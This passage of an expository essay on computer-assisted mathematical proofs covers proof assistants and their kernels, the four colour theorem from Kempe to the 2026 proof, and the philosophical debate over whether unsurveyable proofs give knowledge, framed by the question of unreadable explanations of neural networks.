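# Mathematical proofs no human can survey, and what they suggest about unreadable explanations of neural networks

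## What it means to survey a proof

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the program does its task well. A person who reads the weights learns almost nothing about why the network gives the answers it gives. Some researchers therefore try to develop a *mechanistic account* of a network, which describes its internal parts and how each part contributes to computing the outputs. A complete account would let its reader predict what the network will do on inputs that nobody has tried.

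An explanation of a neural network might be correct and still be beyond any reader. It could run to millions of pages, or describe the network in terms of parts that match no idea people have. Mathematicians have dealt with similar results for fifty years. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their proof used about 250 pages of argument and a computer calculation too long for anyone to repeat by hand. A later proof, of the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to pack equal balls, has 300 pages of text and about forty thousand lines of computer code, and its referees ran out of energy before they could certify it. Mathematicians have had to decide what they know from such proofs, and they have built good tools for checking what they cannot read.

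### Written proofs and formal proofs

A proof in a journal is an argument written by one mathematician for others. Authors skip routine steps, assume a lot of background, sometimes point to a picture, and rely on trained readers to fill the gaps. This works well when proofs are short. The 1963 proof of the odd order theorem, a result about finite groups, took 254 pages and counted as one of the longest in the literature, as Davenport, Poonen and colleagues (2018) note in *Machine-Assisted Proofs ICM 2018 Panel*. Frederick Almgren's "Big Paper" on the geometry of soap bubbles in higher dimensions, written in the 1970s and early 1980s, reached 1,728 pages. The mathematician Thomas Hales wondered how he could come to trust the paper enough to cite it, and wrote in *Formal Proof* (2008) that he would be very fortunate to get through it in a year.

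A *formal proof* leaves no gaps to fill. Its author writes it in a fixed logical language and justifies every inference all the way back to the axioms, so that a program can check each step. Hales gives the smallest example, with S(n) standing for the number after n:

1 + 1 = 1 + S(0) = S(1 + 0) = S(1) = 2

Each equals sign uses exactly one definition or rule. In order, these are the definition of 1 as S(0), the rule m + S(n) = S(m + n), the rule m + 0 = m, and the definition of 2 as S(1).

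For a long time, writing serious mathematics this way looked hopeless. Bourbaki, a group of mainly French mathematicians who rebuilt much of the subject from set theory, called it "absolutely unrealizable". Hales reports a calculation that the number 1 alone takes more than 4 trillion symbols when written out in full in their system. Programs called *proof assistants*, such as Coq (now Rocq), HOL Light, Isabelle and Lean, made formal proofs practical. The user writes a proof in fairly large steps, and the software expands these into the thousands of small steps that the logic requires and checks them.

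### What a kernel checks

The *kernel* of a proof assistant, the small part that users have to trust, checks every step of a formal proof. HOL Light's kernel has ten rules of inference and three axioms, and takes fewer than 500 lines of code. One of the rules lets a user who has proved s = t and t = u conclude that s = u. Suppose the user has proved 1 + 1 = 1 + S(0) and 1 + S(0) = S(1 + 0). The kernel tests whether the right-hand side of the first equation and the left-hand side of the second are the same string of symbols, without doing any arithmetic. Both are 1 + S(0), so it returns a new theorem, 1 + 1 = S(1 + 0). If they had differed, it would have returned an error. Two more applications of the rule give 1 + 1 = 2.

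Users seldom work at this level. *HOL Light*, Harrison's overview of the system he designed, describes a routine that proves simple facts about real numbers, such as that if |c − a| < e and |b| ≤ d, then |(a + b) − c| < d + e. The routine fills several dozen pages of code, and code that long usually contains mistakes. These mistakes cannot produce a false theorem, because the programming language lets a routine create an object of the type "theorem" only through the kernel's rules and definitions. A mistake makes the routine fail or, at worst, prove something true that the user did not ask for.

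A checker can be much simpler than the program that found the proof, mostly because the search is over by the time the checking starts. In 1996 William McCune's program EQN settled the Robbins conjecture, which concerns whether an unusual set of axioms for Boolean algebra (the algebra of "and", "or" and "not") is equivalent to the standard one. The program ran for eight days. In the reconstruction that Hales prints, the proof takes eight numbered lines of substitutions, which a patient person can verify by hand. A checker for that proof has to carry out substitutions correctly, but it doesn't need the code that decided what to try next or have to process the attempts that failed.

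*From Finite Enumeration to Universal Proof* (2026), a paper on verifying cryptographic hardware, compares Lean's small kernel with Z3 and CVC5, two automatic solvers that each have hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Nobody has formally verified that either solver is correct.

A search program can also produce a *certificate*, a record of its computation that a simpler program can check without repeating the search. The slides *HOL Light — from foundations to applications* name this design after N. G. de Bruijn, who in 1968 designed the first program for checking general mathematical proofs. HOL Light instead passes every step through its kernel as the proof is built. Many tools now combine the two approaches. Gappa, for example, bounds the rounding errors in numerical programs and writes certificates that Coq can check.

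*count-catcher* (2026) presents a tool that turns certificates into Lean theorems about how many ways a logical formula can be made true. Users don't have to trust the certificates, because the proof that the tool's checker is sound covers every possible certificate file. A corrupted file may cause the check to fail, but it cannot make the checker accept a false count. The tool runs its checker as compiled code, so users do have to trust Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime system. Proofs called "formally verified" vary a good deal in how much software they rely on.

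The checker must itself be checked. Hales concedes that this is a regress but calls it manageable, since a few hundred lines that many logicians have studied can verify hundreds of thousands of others. As evidence, he reported in 2008 that users had found about three to five bugs in each of the leading systems over 15 to 20 years, and that he knew of only one proof that its authors had to retract because of such a bug, in a system he did not rank among the best. He also proposed translating proofs from one system into another. If each system wrongly accepts a bad proof with probability p, and their faults are independent, then all n systems accept it with probability of roughly pⁿ. Independence is the weakest assumption in that estimate, though the systems' authors did work largely separately. The estimate also covers only faults in the checking, so a theorem that its author stated wrongly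 would pass in all n systems.

### Where surveyability comes from

The word "surveyable" translates several related German terms. The mathematician David Hilbert used one of them in the 1920s, when he proposed to study proofs as finite strings of signs. He wrote that a formalised proof is like a numeral, in that one person can lay it out in full and communicate it to another from beginning to end. Ludwig Wittgenstein took up the idea and, in notes from 1939, made *Übersichtlichkeit* (surveyability or perspicuity) a condition on proof: "Only a structure whose reproduction is an easy task is called a 'proof'."

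Mühlhölzer (2006), in *A mathematical proof must be surveyable*, argues that Wittgenstein's requirement that proofs be surveyable is about copying. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, set out the four parts of Mühlhölzer's reading: it must be possible to reproduce the proof, reproducing it must be easy, people must be able to decide with certainty whether the copy is the same proof, and the copying must resemble copying a picture. Copying can go wrong with a row of ten strokes, for example, because nobody can tell it from a row of eleven at a glance. *"Surveyability" in Hilbert, Wittgenstein and Turing* (2023) uses such rows to explain why people invented better notations. On this reading, surveyability has nothing to do with mathematical understanding. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, adds that it does not require a proof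 to be short or easy.

Wittgenstein aimed the condition at the logical systems of his day, which turned simple sums into strings of signs that no one could reliably compare by eye. Computers complicate his point because they can copy a file of millions of lines exactly and compare two copies in moments. A proof of that length therefore meets the condition if a machine may do the copying, but not if a person must. Enayat leaves open how much of the reproduction and checking machines will take over.

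Philosophers took up the word again after the four colour theorem was proved with a computer in 1976. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that nobody could survey the proof, and that mathematicians therefore knew the theorem partly by experiment. Secco and Pereira rightly complain that he uses the term loosely, sometimes for taking a proof in at a glance and sometimes for checking it line by line. They borrow O. Bradley Bassler's distinction between *local* surveyability, the possibility of checking each step, and *global* surveyability, the possibility of grasping why those steps suffice to prove the theorem. The sense that matters for computer proofs combines the two. A proof is *surveyable* if it is short and clear enough for one competent person to follow every step and take in the whole. This is a much stronger requirement than Wittgenstein's, as Mühlhölzer reads him.

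### Assurance and understanding

A proof can give people *assurance*, which is good reason to believe that the result is true, and *understanding*, which is a grasp of why it is true. Understanding lets a person explain the result, extend it or apply it elsewhere. When proofs were short, the two usually came together, because people became sure of a result by reading and following its proof.

Formal verification can assure us that a proof is correct without anyone understanding it. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture to that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, expects that mathematicians may soon face a verified proof of a major result that nobody understands well enough to explain. He points to a public database of problems posed by Paul Erdős, which already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably correct, but a substantial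 number have not been vouched for by any expert, and several of the people who submitted them have said they are not qualified to do so. Tao counts a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if it has been formally verified.

The philosopher Yehuda Rav argued for that kind of view in 1999 with a thought experiment, which Enayat retells. In it, a machine answers "true" or "false" to any mathematical question. If the only purpose of proofs were to establish truth, mathematicians could stop proving things and ask the machine instead. Rav thought this would be a great loss, because proofs contain the methods, constructions and connections that mathematicians go on to use. Their behaviour supports his view, since they look for new proofs of theorems that everyone already accepts and sometimes value a new proof above the first.

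Still, not everyone who uses a theorem wants what Rav wants. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project in which Lean's kernel checks every mathematical claim behind a hardware design and no human reviews a proof. That may be sensible for a chip designer. Tao's word "incomplete" fits a contribution to mathematics better than a guarantee that a circuit works, so one can consistently accept both his rule and the chip designer's practice. *Stratonovich Waves Driven by Space-Time Gaussian Noise* (2026) presents a long argument produced with AI and treats understanding it as a separate task for later. The researchers hope to find out which ideas make the proof work, and they expect that effort to produce a much shorter proof.

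### Four questions

Assurance and understanding each depend on more than one thing, and it helps to put four questions to any proof that seems too long to read:

1. Is the statement the one intended?
2. What checked the steps?
3. Can one person take in the whole?
4. Does anyone learn why it is true?

The answers to questions 1 and 2 settle how much assurance there is. In the hardware project, review came down to exactly these two.

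Question 1 calls for a *statement check*, in which a person confirms that the formal statement proved is the intended theorem. A kernel cannot do this, because it compares symbols and has no access to the author's intention. Hales prints the formal statement of the Jordan curve theorem, which holds that a closed curve that never crosses itself divides the plane into two connected pieces. The statement takes only a few lines, and a mathematician can read it at once. But it contains terms such as "top2", for the standard topology on the plane, and a full check has to trace the definition of each term down to the primitives of the system. If "top2" were defined wrongly, the kernel would still accept the proof, but the theorem would be about something else. Statement checks are usually far shorter than the proofs they accompany, so people can do them even for proofs they cannot read.

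Questions 3 and 4 can also have different answers, and length is not always the reason. In 2026 mathematicians learned of a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, the claim that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever a certain determinant built from its derivatives is a nonzero constant. The claim is precise, and a brief calculation verifies the counterexample, so one person can go through all of it. Yet the counterexample looks like an accident. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) recounts Tao's observation that a general map of the same degree, seven, would have to satisfy 1,329 equations with only 360 degrees of freedom, so a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the example. Tao then rebuilt the construction from the multiplication of low-degree polynomials and explained most of the apparent coincidences, but he noted that one still lacked a fully satisfactory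 geometric explanation.

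## The four colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie was colouring the counties on a map of England and noticed that he needed only four colours to make neighbouring counties differ. He wondered whether four would do for every map. His question reached the London mathematician Augustus De Morgan, but it was not until 1976 that Appel and Haken gave the first correct proof that four are enough. Other mathematicians have since found more proofs. All of them need a computer and follow a plan that Alfred Kempe, a barrister, published in 1879 with a mistake in it.

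### Kempe's plan and his mistake

The problem is easier to handle as one about graphs. Each country becomes a point, called a *vertex*, and a line, called an *edge*, joins two vertices whenever their countries share a border. One can always draw the edges without crossings, so the graph is *planar*. The task is to give each vertex one of four colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Extra edges only make this harder, so it is enough to colour *triangulations*, the planar graphs whose faces are all triangles. The *degree* of a vertex is the number of its neighbours.

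Kempe argued by contradiction. If some planar graphs need five colours, then one of them, the smallest counterexample, has the fewest vertices. Four colours are enough for any planar graph with fewer vertices, and Kempe tried to use this to colour the counterexample with four colours too.

He found a place to start with a formula of Leonhard Euler. If a connected planar graph has V vertices, E edges and F faces, counting the outside as a face, then V − E + F = 2. In a triangulation every face has three edges and every edge borders two faces, so 3F = 2E, and substituting gives E = 3V − 6. Each edge adds one to the degree of two vertices, so the degrees add up to 2E = 6V − 12. If we take 6 minus the degree of each vertex and add up the results, we get

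6V − (6V − 12) = 12.

The total is positive, so some vertex has degree five or less. Apart from a lone triangle, every triangulation therefore contains a vertex of degree three, four or five, which makes these three configurations an *unavoidable set*. Kempe then had to show that each configuration is *reducible*, meaning that it cannot occur in a smallest counterexample.

If we remove a vertex of degree three and colour the rest of the graph with four colours, the vertex's three neighbours use at most three of them, so one is free for the vertex when we put it back.

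A vertex of degree four needs a new idea. Suppose a vertex v has neighbours north, east, south and west, in that order around it. We remove v and colour the rest of the graph with four colours. If the neighbours use three colours or fewer, v can take an unused one. Otherwise, let north be red, east green, south blue and west yellow. The vertices we can reach from north by stepping only on red and blue vertices form a *Kempe chain*. We can swap red and blue throughout the chain without spoiling the colouring, because any neighbour of the chain outside it is green or yellow. There are two cases, depending on whether the chain contains south.

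- South is not in north's chain. Swap red and blue in the chain. North turns blue, south stays blue, and v can be red.
- South is in north's chain. Then a path of red and blue vertices runs from north to south, and together with v it makes a closed loop that has east on one side and west on the other. A green and yellow chain from east cannot reach west, because it would have to cross the loop. So swap green and yellow in east's chain. East turns yellow, west stays yellow, and v can be green.

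Kempe thought he could settle degree five in the same way, with two swaps. Let v's neighbours be 1 to 5, in order around it. If they use all four colours, one colour appears twice, so let 1 and 3 be red, 2 green, 4 blue and 5 yellow. If the green and blue chain from 2 does not reach 4, or the green and yellow chain from 2 does not reach 5, one swap frees green for v. The hard case is when both chains connect. The green and blue chain then separates 3 from 5, so Kempe swapped red and yellow in 3's chain, which turned 3 yellow. The green and yellow chain separates 1 from 4, so he swapped red and blue in 1's chain, which turned 1 blue. This left no red neighbour, so v could be red.

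Either swap works on its own. But the two walls can cross at a green vertex, and then the swap at 3 may turn some of the yellow vertices in 1's wall red, leaving a gap. The red and blue chain from 1 may pass through this gap to 4, in which case the second swap turns 1 blue but also turns 4 red. Percy Heawood pointed out the error in 1890, eleven years after Kempe published. He also used part of Kempe's argument to prove that five colours always suffice.

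### Why degree five forced a computer

Haken (1978) identified the difficulty in *Combinatorial Aspects of Some Mathematical Problems*, his address to that year's International Congress of Mathematicians. The standard argument works for any piece of a triangulation inside a ring of five vertices, unless the piece is a single vertex, and all attempts to find an essentially stronger argument had failed. Kempe's successors therefore looked for larger pieces to replace the single vertex of degree five. Such a piece, with the degree of each of its vertices specified, is a *configuration*. To prove the theorem, it is enough to find a finite, unavoidable list of reducible configurations.

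Heinrich Heesch, a German geometer who worked on the problem for decades, invented *discharging*, the usual way to prove that a list is unavoidable. Each vertex gets a charge of 6 minus its degree, so the total is always 12. Charge then moves between neighbouring vertices by fixed rules that keep the total the same. Some vertex must therefore end with positive charge, and the configurations where that can happen make up the list.

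Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, works through a small example that Paul Wernicke first proved in 1904. If no vertex has degree below five, the triangulation must contain two adjacent vertices of degree five, or a vertex of degree five next to one of degree six. Suppose a triangulation contains neither pair. Each vertex of degree five starts with charge 1, and all its neighbours have degree seven or more. It sends 1/5 to each neighbour and ends with 0. A vertex of degree six starts with 0 and stays there. A vertex of degree seven starts with −1 and needs six neighbours of degree five to become positive, but two of those six would be adjacent. A vertex of degree eight or more ends with a negative charge even if all its neighbours contribute. So no vertex ends with a positive charge, which is impossible because the total is 12. Wernicke's list is therefore unavoidable,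 but neither pair is reducible, so the list does not prove the four colour theorem.

The test for whether a larger configuration is reducible generalises the argument for degree four. The vertices around the configuration form its *ring*. The rest of the graph is unknown, so the test has to cover every possible colouring of the ring. It first marks the colourings that extend directly to the configuration. For each of the others, it considers every way Kempe chains could connect ring vertices outside the configuration. If in every case some swap gives a marked colouring, this colouring is marked too. This step is repeated until every colouring is marked, which proves the configuration reducible, or until a round adds no marks. In 1913 G. D. Birkhoff used this method to prove that a diamond of four vertices of degree five is reducible. Its ring of six vertices has 31 essentially different colourings,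 of which sixteen extend directly and the other fifteen do so after swaps.

A patient person can check the 31 colourings of a ring of six by hand, but a ring of 14 has 199,291 colourings and a ring of 18 has more than 16 million. A proof on Kempe's plan cannot avoid larger rings, because Edward Moore of the University of Wisconsin constructed a map whose smallest reducible configuration has a ring of 12. Any such proof must therefore include a configuration with at least 22,144 ring colourings, and many arrangements of chains have to be considered for each colouring.

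Heesch could judge by eye, with at least 80 per cent accuracy, whether a configuration was reducible, but that was not good enough for a proof. In 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto, who directed the computer centre at Brookhaven National Laboratory, showed that the theorem would follow if one configuration with a ring of 14 was reducible. Heesch recognised it from his list of reducible configurations. A computer checked it for 26 hours over a weekend and found that it was not reducible.

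### What Appel and Haken did by hand and by machine

Most people working on the problem collected reducible configurations and hoped to assemble an unavoidable set from them. Haken, at the University of Illinois, began with the unavoidable set. Heesch had noticed three features absent from every known reducible configuration, such as a vertex that touches four consecutive vertices of the ring. From 1972 Haken and his colleague Kenneth Appel, an experienced programmer, designed discharging rules that led to configurations without these features. They left most of the reducibility tests until late.

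Appel and Haken describe their work as a dialogue with the computer. For three years a program carried out the discharging, and it began to produce strategies cleverer than theirs. At the end of 1975 the changes they wanted were too large to program, so they abandoned the program and did the discharging by hand. Wherever positive charge could remain, they searched the neighbourhood for a promising configuration and had a computer test it. They limited each test to 30 or 90 minutes, depending on the machine. If a configuration failed or ran out of time, they tried another or altered the rules at that spot. They made about 500 such alterations.

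Appel and Haken finished their proof in June 1976. They had worked out 487 discharging rules and analysed about 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand. They had also tested more than 2,000 configurations, none with a ring larger than 14, in about 1,200 hours on three computers. Their first list had 1,936 configurations. They cut it to 1,482 for publication in 1977 by removing repeats and configurations that contained smaller members of the list. They later reduced it to 1,405 and saw no point in shortening it further if that took more computer time.

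In the 1978 address, Haken also estimated how much work the proof would take without a computer. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026), an essay on machine proofs, quotes his figures. One configuration with a ring of 14 would take about 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work, and the result would be less reliable than the computer's. The full proof would fill perhaps 30,000 printed pages. "But who wanted to see it?" Haken asked. Wilson reports a higher estimate of about five years of 40-hour weeks to check the computer's output for one of the more difficult configurations. Both estimates are rough, but nobody was going to do either amount of work.

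People could check the hand-made part by reading it, and Appel's daughter Laurel found about 800 mistakes in 700 pages, most of them typing errors. She corrected all but fifty herself, and the rest took five days. The ease of the repairs reassured Haken. He reasoned that if a configuration turned out to be bad, others could replace it, so in effect they had thousands of proofs. This is a fair reason not to worry about isolated errors, but it is less reassuring about a fault in the reducibility program, which could affect hundreds of configurations at once. The journal's referees checked for such a fault by running an independent program. Jean Mayer, a French specialist, went through the details of the discharging with Appel over several months.

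Rumours of a serious error spread in the early 1980s. They probably came from a mistake that a German student, Ulrich Schmidt, had found in the discharging part and that took Haken two weeks to correct. Apart from that mistake, a drawing error and some misprints, nobody has found anything significant.

### The proof of 1997 and its formal version

In the 1990s the graph theorists Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to read Appel and Haken's proof and gave up after a week. They worried mainly about the part done by hand, which, as far as they knew, nobody had independently checked in full. They decided it would be more fun to find their own proof, which took a year. Their proof uses 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. They trusted computers more than people to check long case analyses, so they had a computer check both halves of the proof, and anyone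 can repeat the check at home in a few hours.

Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas (1997), in *The Four-Colour Theorem*, also confirmed Heesch's conjecture that a reducible configuration can always be found within two steps of an overcharged vertex. Their proof avoids configurations large enough to wrap around and meet themselves, which Appel and Haken had struggled with. It also gives a faster way to colour a graph with n vertices, with the number of steps growing like n² instead of n⁴. Wilson calculates that a computer performing a million steps a second would colour a graph with 1,000 vertices in one second, compared with more than eleven days using the older method.

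Unlike Robertson's team, Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist then at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, worried more about the code than the text, which he thought people could reasonably check in both proofs (*Formal Proof—The Four-Color Theorem*, 2008). Rerunning the same code gives little evidence that it is correct, because it repeats any mistake the programmer made. In 2000 he set out to prove formally, in the proof assistant Coq, that part of the 1997 code was correct. He succeeded, but his specification of "correct" could itself have been wrong, so he formalised the entire theorem, finishing in 2005. Later steps in a complete proof depend on the specification, so they will fail if it is wrong in a way that matters. People then need to check only the statement of the final theorem.

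Writing out every case as a chain of logical inferences would have been hopeless, since a configuration with a ring of 14 has about 20 million cases and 137 of the 633 configurations are that size. Gonthier instead wrote the reducibility test as a program inside Coq and proved once that any configuration for which it returns "true" is reducible. To prove that a particular configuration is reducible, Coq then only has to apply that result and run the program. This works because Coq's logic treats an expression and its computed value as the same thing, so doing the sum is enough to prove that 2 + 2 = 4, and running the program is enough to check the 20 million cases. The user has to trust the part of Coq that runs programs as well as its rules of inference. The full formal proof is about 60,000 lines long.

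Gonthier began the project to see what Coq could do and was surprised to learn some mathematics from it. Written accounts of the proof rely on drawings of graphs in the plane, which Coq does not accept. He replaced the drawings with a structure he calls a hypermap. This is a finite set of "darts", one at each corner of each region, with three functions that move a dart to another dart around an edge, around a meeting point of borders, or around a region. Applying all three in turn returns every dart to where it started. Counting the cycles of these functions gives one definition of "planar". Gonthier found a second definition, which forbids a certain kind of twisted path and serves as the counterpart of the Jordan curve theorem, and proved that the two definitions agree. As far as he knew, the second definition was new.

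Gonthier concluded that formal proof "compels us to understand why a proof works", but his examples support a narrower claim. Formalising the proof in Coq taught him what the argument needs from the idea of planarity and how much of it rests on Euler's formula alone. It did not make the 633 configurations any easier to understand.

### The proof of 2026

In March 2026 Inoue, Kawarabayashi and four other mathematicians and computer scientists posted *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations and Near-Linear Time Coloring*, a new proof that took them nearly a decade and uses 8,202 configurations. Earlier proofs show that every triangulation contains at least one reducible configuration or one short cycle of a kind that Birkhoff had ruled out in a smallest counterexample. The new theorem guarantees that the number of these grows in proportion to the size of the graph,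 and that no two of them touch.

Discharging alone could not guarantee many configurations. The total charge is 12 whether a triangulation has a hundred vertices or a billion, so positive charge might sit in only a few places, for example if every vertex has degree six except for twelve of degree five. To find many configurations, the team had to look in the flat regions, where every vertex has charge zero after discharging. They found a suitable reducible configuration made entirely of vertices of degree six, and a long list of others for the remaining cases.

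The theorem leads to a much faster way to colour graphs. The 1997 method removes one configuration, colours the smaller graph, puts the configuration back, and makes swaps until its colouring extends. A single swap may run through most of the graph, so each round takes about n steps, and there are about n rounds. The new method has four stages:

1. Remove a large number of configurations that do not touch, which takes out a fixed fraction of the vertices.
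2. Colour the remaining graph by the same method.
3. Put the configurations back uncoloured and make random swaps across the whole graph. Each time, divide the four colours into two pairs at random, and toss a coin for every Kempe chain to decide whether to swap its colours.
4. Whenever the colouring of a ring extends inwards, colour that configuration, and continue until none is left.

A single random change helps many configurations at once. For any given configuration, the pairing of colours is right with probability at least 1/3. At most 18 chains touch the ring, so the change is an improvement with probability at least 1/(3 × 2¹⁸). At most 25 improvements in a row are enough, so the number of rounds grows like log n and the whole method takes about n log n steps. The team also gives a version that makes no random choices.

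These figures describe how the work grows with n and are a poor guide to the speed on an actual map. Multiplying the probabilities for 25 improvements in a row gives a chance of about 1 in 10¹⁴⁷, and the constant in front of n log n includes that factor of 10¹⁴⁷. This is a worst-case estimate, and the method may run much faster in practice.

Random swaps also require a strong form of reducibility, in which swaps alone can repair every colouring of the ring. A swap that makes things worse then does no lasting harm. Some configurations in the older lists lack this property. For those, the argument fills the hole with a smaller patch before colouring the rest. This rules out some ring colourings in advance, but random swaps might bring them back. John Steinberger showed in 2008 that strongly reducible configurations are enough to prove the theorem, though he needed far more configurations than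 the 1997 proof did. Wilson counts 2,832 in Steinberger's list, while Inoue and colleagues count 2,822. The new list includes all of them.

| Year of proof | Configurations | Discharging rules | Largest ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 1,482 | 487 | 14 |
| 1997 | 633 | 32 | 14 |
| 2008 | about 2,800 | 42 | 16 |
| 2026 | 8,202 | 42 | 18 |

The newest proof has about thirteen times as many configurations as the 1997 proof, but people have learned more from it. The extra length makes it possible to prove a stronger theorem, which can be stated in one sentence and used by other mathematicians. Flat regions also occur in large graphs on other surfaces, such as the torus, and the team is now trying to prove colouring theorems there. On 30 October 2026, *Four-Coloring Planar Graphs in Linear Time* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) reduced the colouring time to a fixed multiple of n, which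 is the best possible, using better data structures and no new graph theory. *The Balanced Four-Color Theorem* (Kawarabayashi, Yoneda and Yoneda, 2026) proves a related result, that every planar graph with at least three vertices has a four-colouring in which each colour appears on fewer than half of the vertices.

### The four questions

It is easy to check that the statement of the four colour theorem is the one intended, though two conditions are easy to miss. Each country has to be in one piece, because five divided countries can all border one another. Countries that meet only at a point do not count as neighbours, or a map like a sliced pie would need as many colours as it has slices. Gonthier's formal statement uses only basic notions of topology, so it is quick to check. The statement of the 2026 theorem takes more care, because it depends on technical definitions of configuration,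 containment and touching.

Coq checked all of Gonthier's proof, so the four colour theorem is about as secure as a theorem can be. Nobody has a formal proof of the stronger theorem of 2026. Inoue and colleagues explain its case analysis in prose and pseudocode, and C++ programs carry it out. The programs sort more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighbourhoods into groups and work through them in a couple of hours on 256 processor cores. Inoue and colleagues argue that a formal proof would need an accepted formal account of C++ and its libraries, because the computation is too large for slower languages. Gonthier avoided that need by writing his program inside Coq, so the size of the computation seems to be the real obstacle. Certificates might be a way around it if the programs could produce short enough ones. The team has published the code and asked Gemini, Google's AI model, to check the work, while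 noting that its check guarantees nothing. An independent program like those the referees ran in 1976 would be better evidence.

One person can understand the plan of the four proofs, but not the full argument of any of them. A reader who has followed the degree-four case and Wernicke's example knows the two ideas that the proofs repeat thousands of times. At Haken's rate of 3,000 hours per configuration, the 137 largest configurations in the 1997 list alone would take one person about 200 years of full-time work. By 2026 readers were no longer expected to try, and that year's paper states that "no human needs to look at our configurations".

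Whether anyone learns why the theorem is true depends on how much one expects of an explanation. Ian Stewart, a mathematician and popular writer, complained that Appel and Haken's answer "appears as a kind of monstrous coincidence". Nothing in their proof explains why an unavoidable set of reducible configurations should exist. The 2026 theorem partly answers this by showing that reducible configurations, or short cycles that do the same job, turn up throughout every large triangulation. That makes the success of Kempe's plan look less like luck. But the new proof still rests on thousands of cases, and nobody has a reason for the number four that fits on a page. Appel and Haken thought it conceivable that no such reason exists. "What I would like is a proof without the use of a computer," Carsten Thomassen, who proved the new theorem with five others, told Quanta Magazine for *The Four-Color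 Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof*. He added that he would never stop thinking about it.

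## Can a proof that nobody has surveyed give knowledge?

Many mathematicians had accepted the four colour theorem by 1979, although none of them had read the whole proof. Thomas Tymoczko, a philosopher at Smith College in Massachusetts, argued that year that they did know the theorem, but in a way that no one had known a theorem before. Philosophers call knowledge *a priori* if it rests on reasoning alone, and *a posteriori* or empirical if it depends on observation. Tymoczko's argument, which Secco and Pereira reconstruct, runs roughly as follows:

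1. Proofs, as people have traditionally understood them, convince mathematicians, are surveyable and can be formalised.
2. Appel and Haken's proof convinces mathematicians and could be formalised, but nobody can survey it, because checking the computer's part would take more than a lifetime.
3. Mathematicians accept the computer's part because they trust the machine and its program, and this trust rests on empirical facts.
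4. So either the theorem has no proof, or "proof" now covers arguments that are partly experiments.
5. Mathematicians do count the theorem as proved, so the concept of proof has changed and mathematics has an experimental part.

Tymoczko described Appel and Haken's work as a traditional proof with a gap filled by "a well-thought-out experiment". He concluded that philosophers had to give up or amend four beliefs: that people know every theorem a priori, that mathematics has no empirical content, that it relies on proofs and never on experiments, and that its theorems are more certain than anything in natural science. Some of these beliefs could be false while others are true, since a theorem might depend on empirical evidence and still be more certain than any law of physics.

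### Does a proof have to be surveyable?

Paul Teller answered in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. People survey a proof to find out whether it is correct, and a proof they cannot survey may still be correct. Teller compares the computer to a good mathematician whose complex proof he cannot follow. He would not call that a different kind of proof. If a computer uses our methods of inference, it produces a proof in the old sense. The computer may have made a mistake, but that affects only whether the proof is correct and gives us no reason to change the meaning of "proof".

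De Mol (2012), in *Looking for Busy Beavers*, reports that the philosopher Stuart Shanker resolved Tymoczko's dilemma the other way, holding that only an argument people can survey is a proof and that the four colour theorem therefore had no proof. This makes a theorem's status depend on how fast people read and how long they live, so an argument that takes sixty years to check would be a proof but one that takes two hundred would not. It also conflicts with how mathematicians talk. *Surveyability and Mathematical Certainty* (2017) raises this objection to Wittgenstein's own demand for surveyability, which does not describe how people use the word "proof".

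E. R. Swart's reply, also from 1980, makes it harder still to draw a line. He divided any proof by cases into three parts. The first shows that the theorem is true if every case on a list has a certain property, the second shows that the list is complete, and the third shows that each case has the property. The list may be short enough to check mentally or so long that only a computer can check it. Kempe's argument had a handful of cases and the 1997 proof had 633, but both have this structure.

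Teller and Swart are right, I think, that Appel and Haken did not change the concept of proof.

 

But Tymoczko also wrote of the four-color theorem that no mathematician had "seen a proof that it has a proof", and his critics' replies do not answer that complaint. A proof may exist even if nobody has read it, but people who have not read it need some reason to believe it exists.

Saying that the proof could be formalised does not help much. Pelc (2014), in *Why Do We Believe Theorems?*, argues that formal derivations are so long that, as far as anyone now knows, the mere possibility of one cannot add to our confidence in a theorem. He is discussing ordinary journal proofs, whose formal versions nobody writes. Gonthier's proof is in a better position because its formal version exists and Coq has checked it.

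### Calculation and experiment

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker granted in 1980 that trust in a computer is empirical, but denied that this was new. Someone who multiplies two ten-digit numbers on paper relies on having copied the digits correctly and not skipped a line. She may repeat the calculation because experience has taught her that people make mistakes. On this view, every proof that contains a long calculation rests partly on such trust, so the four colour theorem was not the first theorem known a posteriori. Anyone who accepts this argument must also accept that much of older mathematics is partly empirical.

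The logician Dag Prawitz agreed that people know theorems that depend on big computations only a posteriori, but he did not accept Tymoczko's conclusion about certainty. He said that a computer's report of having found a proof can deserve more trust than a person's. This seems right, and it makes the word "empirical" much less worrying. Haken had similarly judged that working through a configuration by hand would be less reliable than using the machine.

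"Experiment" is a less apt word. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, points out that extensive calculations had long suggested that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but nobody accepted them as a proof. Those calculations tested only some of the infinitely many cases the hypothesis covers. Appel and Haken's program tested every configuration on a finite list, and a separate argument showed that the list was enough. The only empirical question is whether the program ran correctly. If it did, the conclusion follows without generalizing from a sample.

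Some mathematicians have nevertheless used Tymoczko's word for their own work, and De Mol's case study shows why. It concerns Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape by following a small table of instructions. In 1962 Tibor Radó asked which machine with a given number of states, or rows in its table, prints the most 1s on a blank tape before it stops. The question is difficult because some machines never stop, and no general method can identify which ones.

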